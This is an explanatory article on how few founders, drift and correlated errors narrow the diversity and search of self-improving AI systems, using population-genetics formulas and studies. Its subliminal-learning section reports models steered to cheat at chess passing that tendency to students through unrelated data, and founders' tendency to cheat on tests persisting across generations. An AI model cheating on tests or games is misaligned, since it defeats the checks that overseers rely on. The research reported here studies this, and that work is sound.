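# How a small founding population limits diversity and search in self-improving AI systems

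## What a founding population is and what later generations inherit from it

A self-improving AI system makes changed versions of its own models or agents, tests them, and builds the next versions from the ones it keeps. The models or agents it starts from are its founding population, and every later generation descends from them. This population is often tiny. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began with a single coding agent, which rewrote its own code to produce the rest. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that people who use AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, typically start it from one naive solution to their problem.

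Many island and zoo populations descend from a handful of animals, and biologists have a theory of what such populations lose. How much of that theory applies to AI depends on what a new version of a system inherits from its parent and what it gets from elsewhere.

### The self-improvement loop

In each turn of the loop, a *proposer*, usually a language model, takes an existing version (the parent) and writes a changed one (the child). An *evaluator* scores the child, for example by running it on a set of programming tasks. A selection rule then determines which versions can be parents next. The child keeps everything the proposer didn't change, and since most edits are small relative to the version being edited, most of a child is inherited. A founder and all its descendants form a *lineage*.

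Some systems use the latest version as the parent of the next, while others keep an *archive* of earlier versions and select parents from it. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes HGM, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, because the agent's own score does not reliably predict this.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu et al., 2026) uses "recursive" only for systems whose gains also make them better at producing further gains, so repeated optimization alone does not qualify. Systems that don't meet this definition still inherit from their founders in the same way.

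One common kind of system is an agent that rewrites its own *harness*, the code, prompts and tools around a base model. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, gave four language models the same starting harness, a 49-line Python file with one tool and a minimal loop, and let each model improve it over five rounds. In each round, the agent attempted 60 tasks. The same model, running on the same harness, then read the full records of those attempts and edited the harness code. If the edited version ran and stayed within a limit on added lines, it became the parent for the next round. The base model's weights were frozen, so each child inherited them unchanged, along with any code the last edit had not touched.

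Xu's procedure has almost no selection, since it never compares the new version's score with the old one's. On tasks it had not seen, the harness built by the model GPT-5.6 Sol ended about 5 points above the original, while the one built by the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna ended 9 points below. In the first round, Luna added a routine that deletes old conversation history. Runs then grew longer because the model lacked information it needed. Luna misdiagnosed this as useless repetition and, over the next three rounds, cut the retained history from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Because the procedure kept only one lineage and no archive, it had no better version to build on instead.

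Inheritance works differently when models learn from the output of earlier models. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) analyses a version in which a parent model generates *n* samples, the operator may add some real data, and the child model is trained on the pool. The child inherits the frequency of each fact, skill or habit in the sample. Anything the sample missed has frequency zero in the child and all its descendants, unless real data restore it.

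Trained networks can lose variety more slowly or faster than this rule predicts. Gilestro's sequence-generating networks assigned some probability to items they had never seen, which slowed the loss, while an image-generating network concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster. The image network began with thirty kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke widths). After fifteen generations, each trained only on the previous generation's drawings, it drew only one kind, even though no evaluator had preferred that kind to the others.

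In program evolution, the population consists of pieces of code, and the language model that edits them is not part of it. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's procedure. The system draws a parent program and some other earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt with their scores. The language model returns a set of code edits, which the system applies to the parent to produce a child. It then runs the child and stores it with its score, deleting some programs when the database is full. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes FunSearch and OpenEvolve as following broadly the same scheme.

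A descendant in a program-evolving system may not keep a single line of the founding program, but the language model that writes every change stays the same. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They observed that runs with only high-end models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper ones as well. They suggest that a weaker model adds variance, which is a guess but fits the structure of the system. A count of the system's founders should include the language model as well as the seed program.

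### Founder effect, bottleneck and drift

The idea of a founder effect goes back to the biologist Ernst Mayr, who argued in 1942 that a population begun by a single pair carries only a small part of the variability of the population it came from. Tyler reproduces the passage in *The Real Founder Effect*. Mayr's example is the reef heron, which is either gray or white. Over most of its range, 10 to 30 percent of the birds are white, but all of them are gray on the Marquesas Islands and in New Zealand, and half are white on the Tuamotu Islands. Mayr attributed these differences to which birds happened to settle each place. He thought founders could explain why even some rather large populations are uniform. Growth by itself does not add to the variability that the founders brought.

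Tyler objects that founders are often not a random sample, since animals that cross a barrier before the rest of their species probably have unusual strength and stamina. This applies more strongly to AI systems, where an operator can pick founders for their high scores. Models that excel on the same test may well resemble one another more than models picked at random.

A *bottleneck* is a similar narrowing at a later stage, when the number of lineages that contribute to the next generation falls sharply. It can result from drift or selection. *Drift* is random change in how common variants are, which happens because each generation is a finite sample of the last. Suppose half of a large population of agents writes its log files in one format and half in another, and the format has no effect on scores. If the operator copies four agents at random and discards the rest, there is a 1 in 8 chance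 that all four use the same format and the other is lost. *Selection* changes the mix because variants differ in how well they score. A rule that always copies the top scorer doesn't rely on this kind of random sampling, and it can reduce a population's variety even faster.

The number of founders, the later population size and the number of lineages that still breed are different quantities, though discussions of small populations easily confuse them. The northern elephant seal fell to about 30 animals in the 1890s and now numbers in the hundreds of thousands, but a dominant bull may mate with up to 100 females, so only a few males father each generation. Memorial University's *Effect of Bottlenecks on heterozygosity (Chakraborty et al. 1975)* summarises a 1975 model that varies the first two quantities separately by combining 2 or 10 founders with slow or fast growth. Growth matters because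 a population that stays small keeps losing diversity through genetic drift.

Wright (1931), in *Evolution in Mendelian Populations*, introduced the *effective population size* to account for uneven breeding. It is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring* quotes Wright's observation that parents leave very unequal numbers of surviving offspring, by selection or by accident, and that this pushes the effective size far below the actual number of parents. Mergeay (2024), in *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size*, argues that predicting how a population evolves requires both the effective size and the headcount.

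In an AI system, the population can be far larger than the number of founders whose descendants breed. An operator might start with eight agents, grow the population to 800, and from then on breed only from the descendants of one founder. Anything that only the other seven founders had then cannot pass to the next generation by descent.

### Measuring variety: *H* and the effective number

Population geneticists measure variety by asking how often two random draws from a population differ in type. If type *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the population, two draws are both of type *i* with probability *pᵢ*². Summing over the types gives the chance of a match, and the rest is the *heterozygosity*:

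*H* = 1 − Σ*pᵢ*²

The same sum gives the *effective number* of types, 1/Σ*pᵢ*², which is how many equally common types would produce the variety observed.

Take eight coding agents, six of which run on base model A and two on base model B. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so Σ*p*² = 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625. That makes *H* = 0.375 and the effective number 1/0.625 = 1.6. Eight agents on two base models are thus, by this measure, less varied than a population split evenly between two. Other ways to fill the same eight places give these values:

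| Base models of the eight agents | Σ*p*² | *H* | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Seven on A, one on B | 0.781 | 0.219 | 1.28 |
| Six on A, two on B | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.6 |
| Four on A, four on B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Eight different base models | 0.125 | 0.875 | 8 |

The formula allows the same agent to be drawn twice. If the two agents must be distinct, the probability that they differ in base model in the six-and-two population is 24/56, or about 0.43, rather than 0.375. In so small a group, this gap can matter when comparing figures. Increasing the number of agents without changing the proportions leaves *H* the same, so 600 agents on A and 200 on B also have *H* = 0.375. Changing how agents are sorted into types can change *H* a lot. If each of the eight agents has its own harness and the operator sorts by harness, *H* is 0.875 for the same agents.

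The effective number of types describes a population's mix at one moment, while Wright's effective population size, despite the similar name, describes how fast chance will change that mix.

### Unreachable designs and improbable ones

Low variety at the start can keep a system from finding a good design in two ways. First, it can make the design unreachable. A design is *reachable* if some chain of changes from the founders produces it with positive probability. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) makes this notion precise for programs that all descend from one root. If no chain leads to a design, more computing time won't help. In the running example, suppose both agents on base model B drop out and the loop can edit harnesses but cannot swap base models. Every design that depends on B is then unreachable, however long the remaining agents rewrite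 their code.

Other designs are reachable but unlikely to appear in a practical number of attempts. If each attempt produces the needed change with probability *q*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. For *q* = 1/10,000, a run that makes 80 new agents, as many as Zhang and colleagues made, has a 0.8% chance. Reaching 63% takes 10,000 attempts, and reaching 95% takes about 30,000. Zhang and colleagues give every agent in their archive a non-zero chance of becoming a parent, so that any path to improvement stays feasible "given sufficient compute". This keeps old branches open, but it cannot help if the proposer never writes the needed edit, and an operator cannot use it to judge whether the available budget is close to sufficient.

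The two cases look alike from outside, because in both the design fails to appear. Xu let the models edit any part of the harness, and the instructions listed skills, memory and subagents as possible additions, but none of the four models added any of them. With one five-round run per model, there were 20 edits in total. If all four models share the same rate, zero occurrences in 20 edits is compatible, at the 95% level, with a chance of up to about 14% per edit. The result therefore gives no reason to call these components unreachable, and the models could presumably write a subagent, since their instructions mention the option. The experiment does suggest that these models tend to make a much narrower range of edits than they are free to make.

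### Where the analogy with biology is weak

Mutations in DNA are random and roughly reversible, as Harris points out, whereas a language model makes changes for a purpose. A single edit can replace most of a program, so a child may have little in common with its parent, and a poor founder need not hold its descendants back for long. But purposeful edits also tend to be similar. All four of Xu's models added output truncation and history compaction in the first round, mostly because the seed harness was visibly failing without them. A formula that assumes steady, unbiased mutation can therefore overstate the founders' influence on an AI lineage or understate how similar its edits will be.

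AI systems also pass on what a parent has learned. In one of Gilestro's experiments, each child starts from its parent's *adapter* (a small set of trained weights added to a frozen model) and trains it further on a new skill. Lamarck proposed this kind of inheritance for animals, but biologists rejected it. Inheriting learned skills lets a lineage build up abilities that none of its founders had, without waiting for a chance mutation. The theory of learned behaviour fits this case better than genetics does, and *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* adapts Wright's measure to it.

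Finally, people control which variants reproduce. An operator who saved the files can revive a discarded agent years later, whereas an extinct line of seals is gone for good. Operators can also guarantee every lineage a place in the next generation, so that chance cannot eliminate any of them. But in Harris's model, people decide only which programs get computing resources, not which successors a program will propose, and this limit matters for a small founding population.

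## Counting how many founders really differ

Eight founding agents may offer little more variety than one if they all run on the same base model and a single proposer writes every change to them. For a more useful measure than headcount, the operator can count how many different versions the system has of each component the founders inherit.

### Taking the inventory

For each founder, the inventory lists the base model, the harness, any seed data or programs, the proposer that will write changes and the evaluator that will score them. The operator then marks every component that several founders share and calculates the effective number, 1/Σ*p*², for each component.

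In the earlier example, six agents use base model A and two use base model B, and each of the eight has its own harness. Suppose five of the harnesses are based on the same open-source template and the other three have separate origins. Half of the agents start with one library of example solutions and half with another. Model A proposes all the changes, and a fine-tuned copy of A does the scoring.

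| Component | How the eight agents divide | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6, 2 | 1.6 |
| Harness, by exact version | 1 each | 8 |
| Harness, by origin | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 2.3 |
| Seed programs | 4, 4 | 2 |
| Proposer | 8 | 1 |
| Evaluator | 8 | 1 |

Averaging these numbers would hide the lack of variety in proposers. Eight harnesses do not make up for a single proposer, since one model writes every later edit to them. Adding a second base model as a proposer would raise the proposer count. It also helps to check whether one model appears in several rows. Model A is the proposer, the base model of six agents and the ancestor of the evaluator, so a mistake that A makes consistently could enter through an edit and then go unnoticed in scoring.

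The two harness rows differ only in what counts as "the same". Base models raise the same question, because eight models with different names can share one ancestor. Hugging Face, a public repository, passed three million models by 2026, and Gilestro describes most models in such repositories as fine-tunes, distillations or merges of a few foundation models. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists a family of 143 models descended from one checkpoint, Qwen2.5-7B, so any eight founders picked from that list would share the same root.

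*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a *model tree* as having a pretrained model at the root and exactly one parent for each fine-tuned model. For founders that fit this definition, counting the distinct roots is a quick and cautious way to count how many differ. Merged models do not fit because they have several parents. The tree also does not record distillation, in which one model learns from another's output without inheriting its weights.

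### The effective number of founders in animal pedigrees

Zoos have the same counting problem, complicated by some founders leaving many more descendants than others. Lacy (1989), in *Analysis of founder representation in pedigrees*, introduced *founder equivalents*, also known as the effective number of founders, which is the number of equally contributing founders that would be expected to produce the diversity of the present population. Boichard, Maignel and Verrier explain the calculation in *The value of using probabilities of gene origin to measure genetic variability*. A gene drawn from an animal has a 1/2 chance of coming from each parent and a 1/4 chance of coming from each grandparent. Tracing these chances back through the pedigree and averaging over the population gives each founder *k* a contribution *cₖ*. The contributions sum to 1, and the effective number of founders is 1/Σ*cₖ*².

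*Analysing the pedigree to identify undesirable losses of genetic diversity* (Moreno, Cervantes and colleagues, 2024) uses a studbook to trace the captive population of Cuvier's gazelle, which began with one breeding male and three females. If the male had supplied half of the genes and the females had shared the other half equally, the contributions would be 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the four founders would count as three. In fact, one female's maternal line died out. The population kept growing, and the studbook eventually listed 1,777 animals. Among the 153 alive in May 2023, the mean inbreeding coefficient was 0.305, so an animal's two copies of a gene had, on average, about a 30% chance of descending from the same ancestral copy.

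Most AI agents have only one parent, so a founder's contribution is the share of the current population that descends from it. If 60% of an archive descends from one of eight founders and 20% from each of two others, the effective number of founders is 1/(0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04), or about 2.3. For a merged model, the operator has to divide the ancestry among its parents.

The result can still be much too high. The method treats founders as unrelated, which is probably untrue in practice, according to *Genetic analysis of the endangered Cleveland Bay horse*. Boichard and colleagues point out that it also misses bottlenecks that come after the founders. For example, a group of full siblings traced back to its four grandparents has an effective number of founders of four, and the figure doubles with each further generation traced, even though all the siblings' genes came through two parents. To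 correct for this, their *effective number of ancestors* is based on the smallest set of ancestors, founders or not, that accounts for the population's genes. Similarly, if an operator merges eight specialist models equally into one and starts the loop from the result, the effective number of founders is eight, but the effective number of ancestors is one.

Gaps in the records also inflate the number, because an animal with unknown parents counts as a new founder. In simulated populations, Boichard and colleagues deleted parentage records for 10% of both sexes or for 20% of the females. After six generations, the estimated effective number of founders was 47 to 72% too high. The count for an AI system could be distorted in the same way if developers do not disclose the founders' training history.

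### The chance that at least one founder has a skill

An operator may also want to know how likely it is that at least one founder has a particular skill. Gilestro gives a formula for this. If each of *N* founders has the skill with probability *q*, and the correlation between founders is ρ, the probability is

ρ*q* + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ)

The formula treats correlation as all-or-nothing. With probability ρ, the founders are all copies of one another for this skill, so the chance that the skill is missing is *q* however many founders there are. With probability 1 − ρ, they are independent, and the skill is missing only if each founder separately lacks it.

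For eight founders that each have a 20% chance of holding the skill, (1 − *q*)ᴺ is 0.8⁸, or 0.168, so independent founders would have an 83% chance of including it. At ρ = 0.5, the chance is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.832, or 52%. At ρ = 0.9, it is 26%, not much better than the 20% chance with a single founder.

| Founders | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% | 22% |
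| 8 | 83% | 52% | 26% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 60% | 28% |

At ρ = 0.5, going from eight founders to a hundred raises the chance by only 8 percentage points, and adding more founders would never raise it above 60%. Lowering ρ to 0.25 with just eight founders would raise it to 67%.

### How similar separately built models are

Two good models agree on many questions because both are right, so their mistakes give a better idea of how alike they are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 349 models gave to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and that 71 models gave to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have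 matched 13% and 33% of the time.

On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models made more similar mistakes even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. Kim's team reports that Goel and colleagues, using a different measure of similarity in 2025, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. An operator who picks the eight highest scorers as founders is therefore likely to get models that fail on the same problems.

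Comparing wrong answers may also reveal a relationship between models that their documentation leaves out. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, yet Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Other studies measure the correlation between models' errors directly, which gives a rough value for ρ. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found average correlations of 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder set, using 15 models from nine providers. Correlations within model families were only slightly higher, at 0.53 and 0.40. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a wider gap for 17 vision-language models, with 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models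 on rough numerical estimates and found that errors were no more alike within families than across them, to within the precision of the data. Choosing founders from different developers thus seems to help somewhat, but it leaves them far from independent. With eight founders and *q* = 0.2, the chance of having the skill falls from 59% at a correlation of 0.38 to 41% at 0.67.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts such correlations into a number of independent voters. For *k* models with average error correlation φ, the effective number is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ). Kohli had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences and found φ = 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

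Kohli's data also allow a check on Gilestro's formula. The nine models had an average error rate of 32.5%. If their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong on about 0.004% of the items, whereas the formula with ρ = 0.391 predicts 12.7%. All nine were wrong on 5.1%, which is far more than independence implies but less than the formula predicts, because the formula treats correlation as all-or-nothing and real correlation is not.

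No formula based on pairwise correlations can fully determine how many founders really differ. Chen proves that groups of models can have the same individual accuracies and pairwise correlations but differ in how often all their members fail together. On 330 mathematics problems, 67 models all failed on 17 (5.2%), although a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 shared failures, the true rate could be between 3% and 8%. It is safer to run all the founders on the same tasks and count the tasks that none of them solves.

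Some of the correlation reflects hard questions, and researchers disagree about how much. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) attributes most of it to shared difficulty, estimated from the models' own errors. Kohli measures difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagree about an item, and finds that difficulty explains only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. An item that is easy for people but hard for every model counts as difficult in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* and as a shared error in Kohli's analysis. Either way, none of the models available to an operator choosing founders can supply the missing skill.

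Correlated founders can still be worth having. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and a self-improving system with reliable tests can keep a lone correct answer that a vote would discard. Multiple-choice questions exaggerate this benefit, since a model can guess correctly. Free-response questions are closer to writing code, and when Chen put graduate-level science questions in that form, all the models failed on the same 12.7%.

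### The Artificial Hivemind debate

Multiple-choice questions also leave little room for ideas, so some researchers have compared what models write when many answers are acceptable. Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time. They reported that the responses formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. They saw this kind of convergence as a threat to human creativity and argued that to fix it, developers must change how they train models.

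Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models from three companies and found one dominant idea and many rare ones. A river metaphor appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses and a weaver metaphor in 13.6%, and some responses contained several metaphors. In responses from 43 models that Jiang's team shared with them, the shares were 90.2% for the river and 3.3% for the weaver.

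Kim and colleagues also objected to the way Jiang's team measured similarity. Between 20 and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the threshold for near-identical responses, apparently because they answered the same prompt in a similar style. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so this doesn't explain all of the similarity Jiang's team found. Jiang's team had no human responses for comparison, but Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

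This suggests that almost every founder will supply the most common idea and that any useful differences will be in the rare ones. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether each model has its own rare ideas or they all share the same ones. Without knowing that, an operator can't tell how much another founder would add.

### Subliminal learning

Founders with a common base model can also pass on traits that no one sees in the data. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model acquires a trait from training data unrelated to that trait. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it generate number sequences and trained a student model on the numbers alone. The student came to prefer owls too. This worked when teacher and student had the same base model but failed when they had different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. Cloud's team gave a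 theoretical argument that if two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output, even on an unrelated subject, tends to move its weights in the direction the other's have already moved.

Skills and a tendency to cheat can spread this way, as well as harmless preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. They filtered out anything about counting or spelling, but the student's counting accuracy still rose from 27% to 60%. In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat at computer chess and trained students on its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the untrained model.

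A shared base model makes the effect much stronger, but later work shows that it is not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for that animal than any control student, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a similar contrast between larger models. After training on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model that preferred cats, a Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers and a Llama student in a few percent.

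Tang and colleagues then changed the training method so that the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its own probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word). With this method, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and pairs with the same base no longer had a consistent advantage.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. They found that it depended on the size of the adapter used in training, faded when the student's instructions changed between training and testing, and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. Because the effect is sensitive to the setup, an operator cannot assume that it will occur or that it won't.

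This matters most for a founder with a fault, such as a tendency to cheat on tests. If later generations train on that founder's output, deleting every example of cheating may not stop them from picking up the tendency, especially if they share its base model. In a loop that edits only harnesses, the weights never change, so subliminal learning cannot occur, but any fault in the base model remains in every generation.

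Evaluators from the same base as the agents may accept mistakes they would make themselves. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company or family. A selection rule that relies on such a judge will favour agents that share its errors. Adding judges helps little if their errors coincide, as they did for Kohli's nine. If the evaluator also provides token-by-token probabilities for training, as the teacher did in Tang's second method, its traits may pass to the agents it scores. Those experiments do not cover evaluators that return only a single score. Running a program against known correct outputs avoids the shared errors, unless a related model wrote the expected outputs.

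### What one base model can still supply

Agents built on one base model can still differ in useful ways, and the best evidence is for differences that come from training. Gilestro trained three specialists from one frozen 7-billion-parameter model, on list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. On hard versions of these tasks, sending each question to the specialist trained for it scored 0.50, while the best single specialist scored 0.41. In another experiment, two small image classifiers started from the same trained network, and each learned classes that the other lacked. Each scored about 0.50, while a model made by averaging their weights scored 0.955. Counted by base model, each of these populations has an effective number of 1, but its members varied because Gilestro deliberately gave them different training data.

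The case for counting harnesses as real differences between founders is weaker. Xu's experiments showed that editing only the harness can raise or lower a frozen model's score by several points. But a difference in score does not show that each harness solves tasks the other doesn't, which would be the reason to keep both. There is some indirect support for counting roles, which an operator usually assigns through the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased the diversity of models' responses, but they measured differences in text, not in the problems the models could solve.

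In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, one model's estimates varied almost independently around its average for each question. Averaging thirty of them therefore removes most of the random variation but leaves the model's bias. The same is true of averaging estimates from copies of one model under different names.

To check whether two harnesses on one model count as two founders, an operator can run each several times on the same tasks. They count as two if each reliably solves some tasks that the other does not. If their results differ no more than those of two runs of the same harness, they count as one founder for those tasks.

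## Estimating what a small founding population loses

An operator can use formulas from population genetics to estimate how much variety is lost when a few founders are picked from a larger pool, and how much more is lost by chance later. The formulas assume that chance alone decides which variants survive and that no new variants arise, so they provide a baseline for comparison with a real system.

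### Loss at founding

Suppose the operator draws *N* founders at random from a large pool of agents, called the source, and each founder has one version of the component of interest, such as the base model. The founders are then like *haploid* organisms, which have one copy of each gene. Most animals have two copies, so the formulas for them use 2*N* where the formulas here use *N*.

Now draw two agents at random from the founders, allowing the same one twice. With probability 1/*N*, both draws land on the same founder and cannot differ. Otherwise they land on two founders that came independently from the source, and these differ with probability *H*. On average, then,

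*H* among the founders = (1 − 1/*N*) × *H* in the source

Eight founders keep 87.5% of the source's *H*, two keep half, and a single founder keeps none.

Losses are much greater among rare variants. If a variant has frequency *p* in the source, one founder lacks it with probability 1 − *p*, and all *N* founders lack it with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Eight founders miss a 5% variant with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. The operator needs about 3/*p* founders for a 95% chance of including a variant. The exact numbers are 59 for a 5% variant and 299 for a 1% variant.

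| Founders | Average share of *H* kept | Chance of missing a 5% variant | Chance of missing a 1% variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 98% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 66% | 92% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 82% |
| 59 | 98.3% | 4.8% | 55% |

*H* falls only a little when the founding population is small because it gives rare variants very little weight. Suppose the agents in the source follow 20 different design principles, each with a 5% share, so *H* is 0.95. Eight random founders have an average *H* of 0.83, which still seems high, but on average they include only 6.7 of the 20 principles.

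Founders that resemble one another are more likely to miss a variant. By Gilestro's formula for correlated founders, a correlation of 0.4 raises the chance that eight founders miss a variant with a frequency of 5% from 66% to 78%. Chen and Kohli measured correlations in this range for models' errors. An operator who can see the variants in advance can do much better than random sampling, for example by picking one agent from each of eight design principles so that all eight are represented.

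### Loss by drift

If the population stays small, every new generation is another small sample. The standard model of this process is the Wright-Fisher model, in which each generation consists of *n* random draws from the one before. Each round of drawing multiplies the expected *H* by 1 − 1/*n*, for the same reason as at founding, so after *t* generations

*H*ₜ = *H*₀(1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ

In a population of *n* = 8, about 7% of the founders' *H* is left after *t* = 20 generations. *H* halves roughly every five generations at this size, and about every 0.7*n* generations in larger populations.

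In the earlier example of eight agents, six run on base model A and two on B. If the operator refills the eight places each round by copying agents at random, the expected *H* falls from 0.375 to 0.026 in 20 generations. This is an average over possible runs, and no single run has that value. In at least 88% of runs, only one base model is left by then. The chance of losing B in the first round is 0.75⁸, or 10%. If the copying goes on long enough, B disappears with probability 75% and fills all eight places with probability 25%, which was its share at the start.

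When the population size changes, the fraction of *H* kept is the product of the factors for each generation's size. A population that begins with eight agents and doubles every generation keeps 88% of the founders' *H* however long it runs, so fast growth prevents most of the later loss. When parents leave unequal numbers of descendants, *n* should be Wright's effective population size. If an operator keeps 800 agents but draws eight at random each round to be the parents of all the rest, the effective size is about eight.

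### What *n* counts in an AI system

*n* is the number of agents in a loop that copies agents, and the number of training samples in a loop that retrains a model on its predecessor's output. Gilestro treats each sample as an individual, so a system with only one model at a time can have a population of thousands.

A model retrained on 10,000 samples per generation loses 0.2% of its expected *H* in 20 generations, whereas eight randomly copied agents lose 93%. The retrained model can still lose rare knowledge, because a fact that appears in one in 10,000 of the parent's outputs has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first generation's 10,000 samples.

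Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, derived a simple approximation for how long a rare variant lasts. The chance that a variant with starting frequency *p* is extinct by generation *t* is about

exp(−2*np*/*t*)

For *n* = 10,000, this gives:

| Starting frequency | Extinct by generation 10 | By generation 20 | By generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
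| 1 in 100 | Almost never | Almost never | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% | 37% | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% | 90% | 98% |

Increasing the sample tenfold multiplies all the waiting times by ten. The approximation treats drift as a continuous process, and Benati and colleagues found that it works from about 200 samples upwards but breaks down for small populations. It therefore suits retraining but not a few agents, where the operator can simulate the draws instead.

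Some systems need both calculations. For example, an operator might keep eight models, retrain each on 10,000 samples of its own output, and then refill the eight places by copying. Retraining slowly removes rare facts from each model, but the bigger problem will usually be that copying into only eight places quickly eliminates whole models.

### How well the theory predicts trained networks

For the simplest learners, the match with population genetics is exact. In Gilestro's basic model of retraining, the child copies the frequencies in its training sample, which is the Wright-Fisher process. His simulations agreed with the formula for *H*ₜ to within 0.5%. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves the corresponding result for a text model that stores only word frequencies. If each new corpus is a finite sample of such a model's output, rare words keep the same expected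 frequency, but chance fluctuations eliminate them first.

These results concern learners that copy frequencies perfectly, which a neural network may not do. Benati and colleagues tested whether the results still hold for a small network that learned to predict sequences moving among 30 states. They trained it first on true sequences and then repeatedly on its own predictions, with 100,000 samples per round, until it stopped producing one of the states. Over 100 repetitions, the first state disappeared after about 311 rounds on average, and the spread of extinction times closely followed the theory. They concluded that sampling noise governs the loss of the first state in this setting, whatever the architecture.

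But they tested one kind of network, and the kind of network mattered in Gilestro's experiments. In his terms, the sequence-generating networks that lost variety more slowly than drift predicts *smooth* the distribution, while the image generator that went from producing thirty kinds of digit to producing one *sharpens* it.

Gilestro reproduced both departures by adding one adjustable parameter to the copying step. For smoothing, the parameter is a mutation rate that brings back a little of everything, and for sharpening, a temperature that exaggerates existing differences. The drift formula can therefore serve as a baseline if the operator measures the size and direction of a given model's bias. A trial of a few generations would show whether the model loses rare outputs faster or slower than its sample size implies. A smoothing network also produces variants that were never in the real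 data, so a simple count of surviving types can overstate how much of the original diversity it has kept.

A variant lost in retraining cannot return without outside data, so Gilestro compares the process to Muller's ratchet, the irreversible build-up of harmful mutations in asexual populations. His simulations reproduce only the irreversibility, not the build-up of harmful mutations. In them, a population that adopted its own collapsed output as its new standard never regained the lost items, even when it later received real data. An operator therefore has to act while a copy survives in another lineage, an archive or the original data.

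### Model collapse

Machine-learning researchers call this loss *model collapse*. Papers published in 2024 by Shumailov and colleagues and by Alemohammad and colleagues studied single models that learned from their own output. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) summarises this work as showing that the rarest parts of the distribution disappear first and quality declines afterwards. Gilestro credits the connection with drift to Crutchfield and Whalen, who in 2012 described the same process in chains of learners that each infer a model from the previous one's output.

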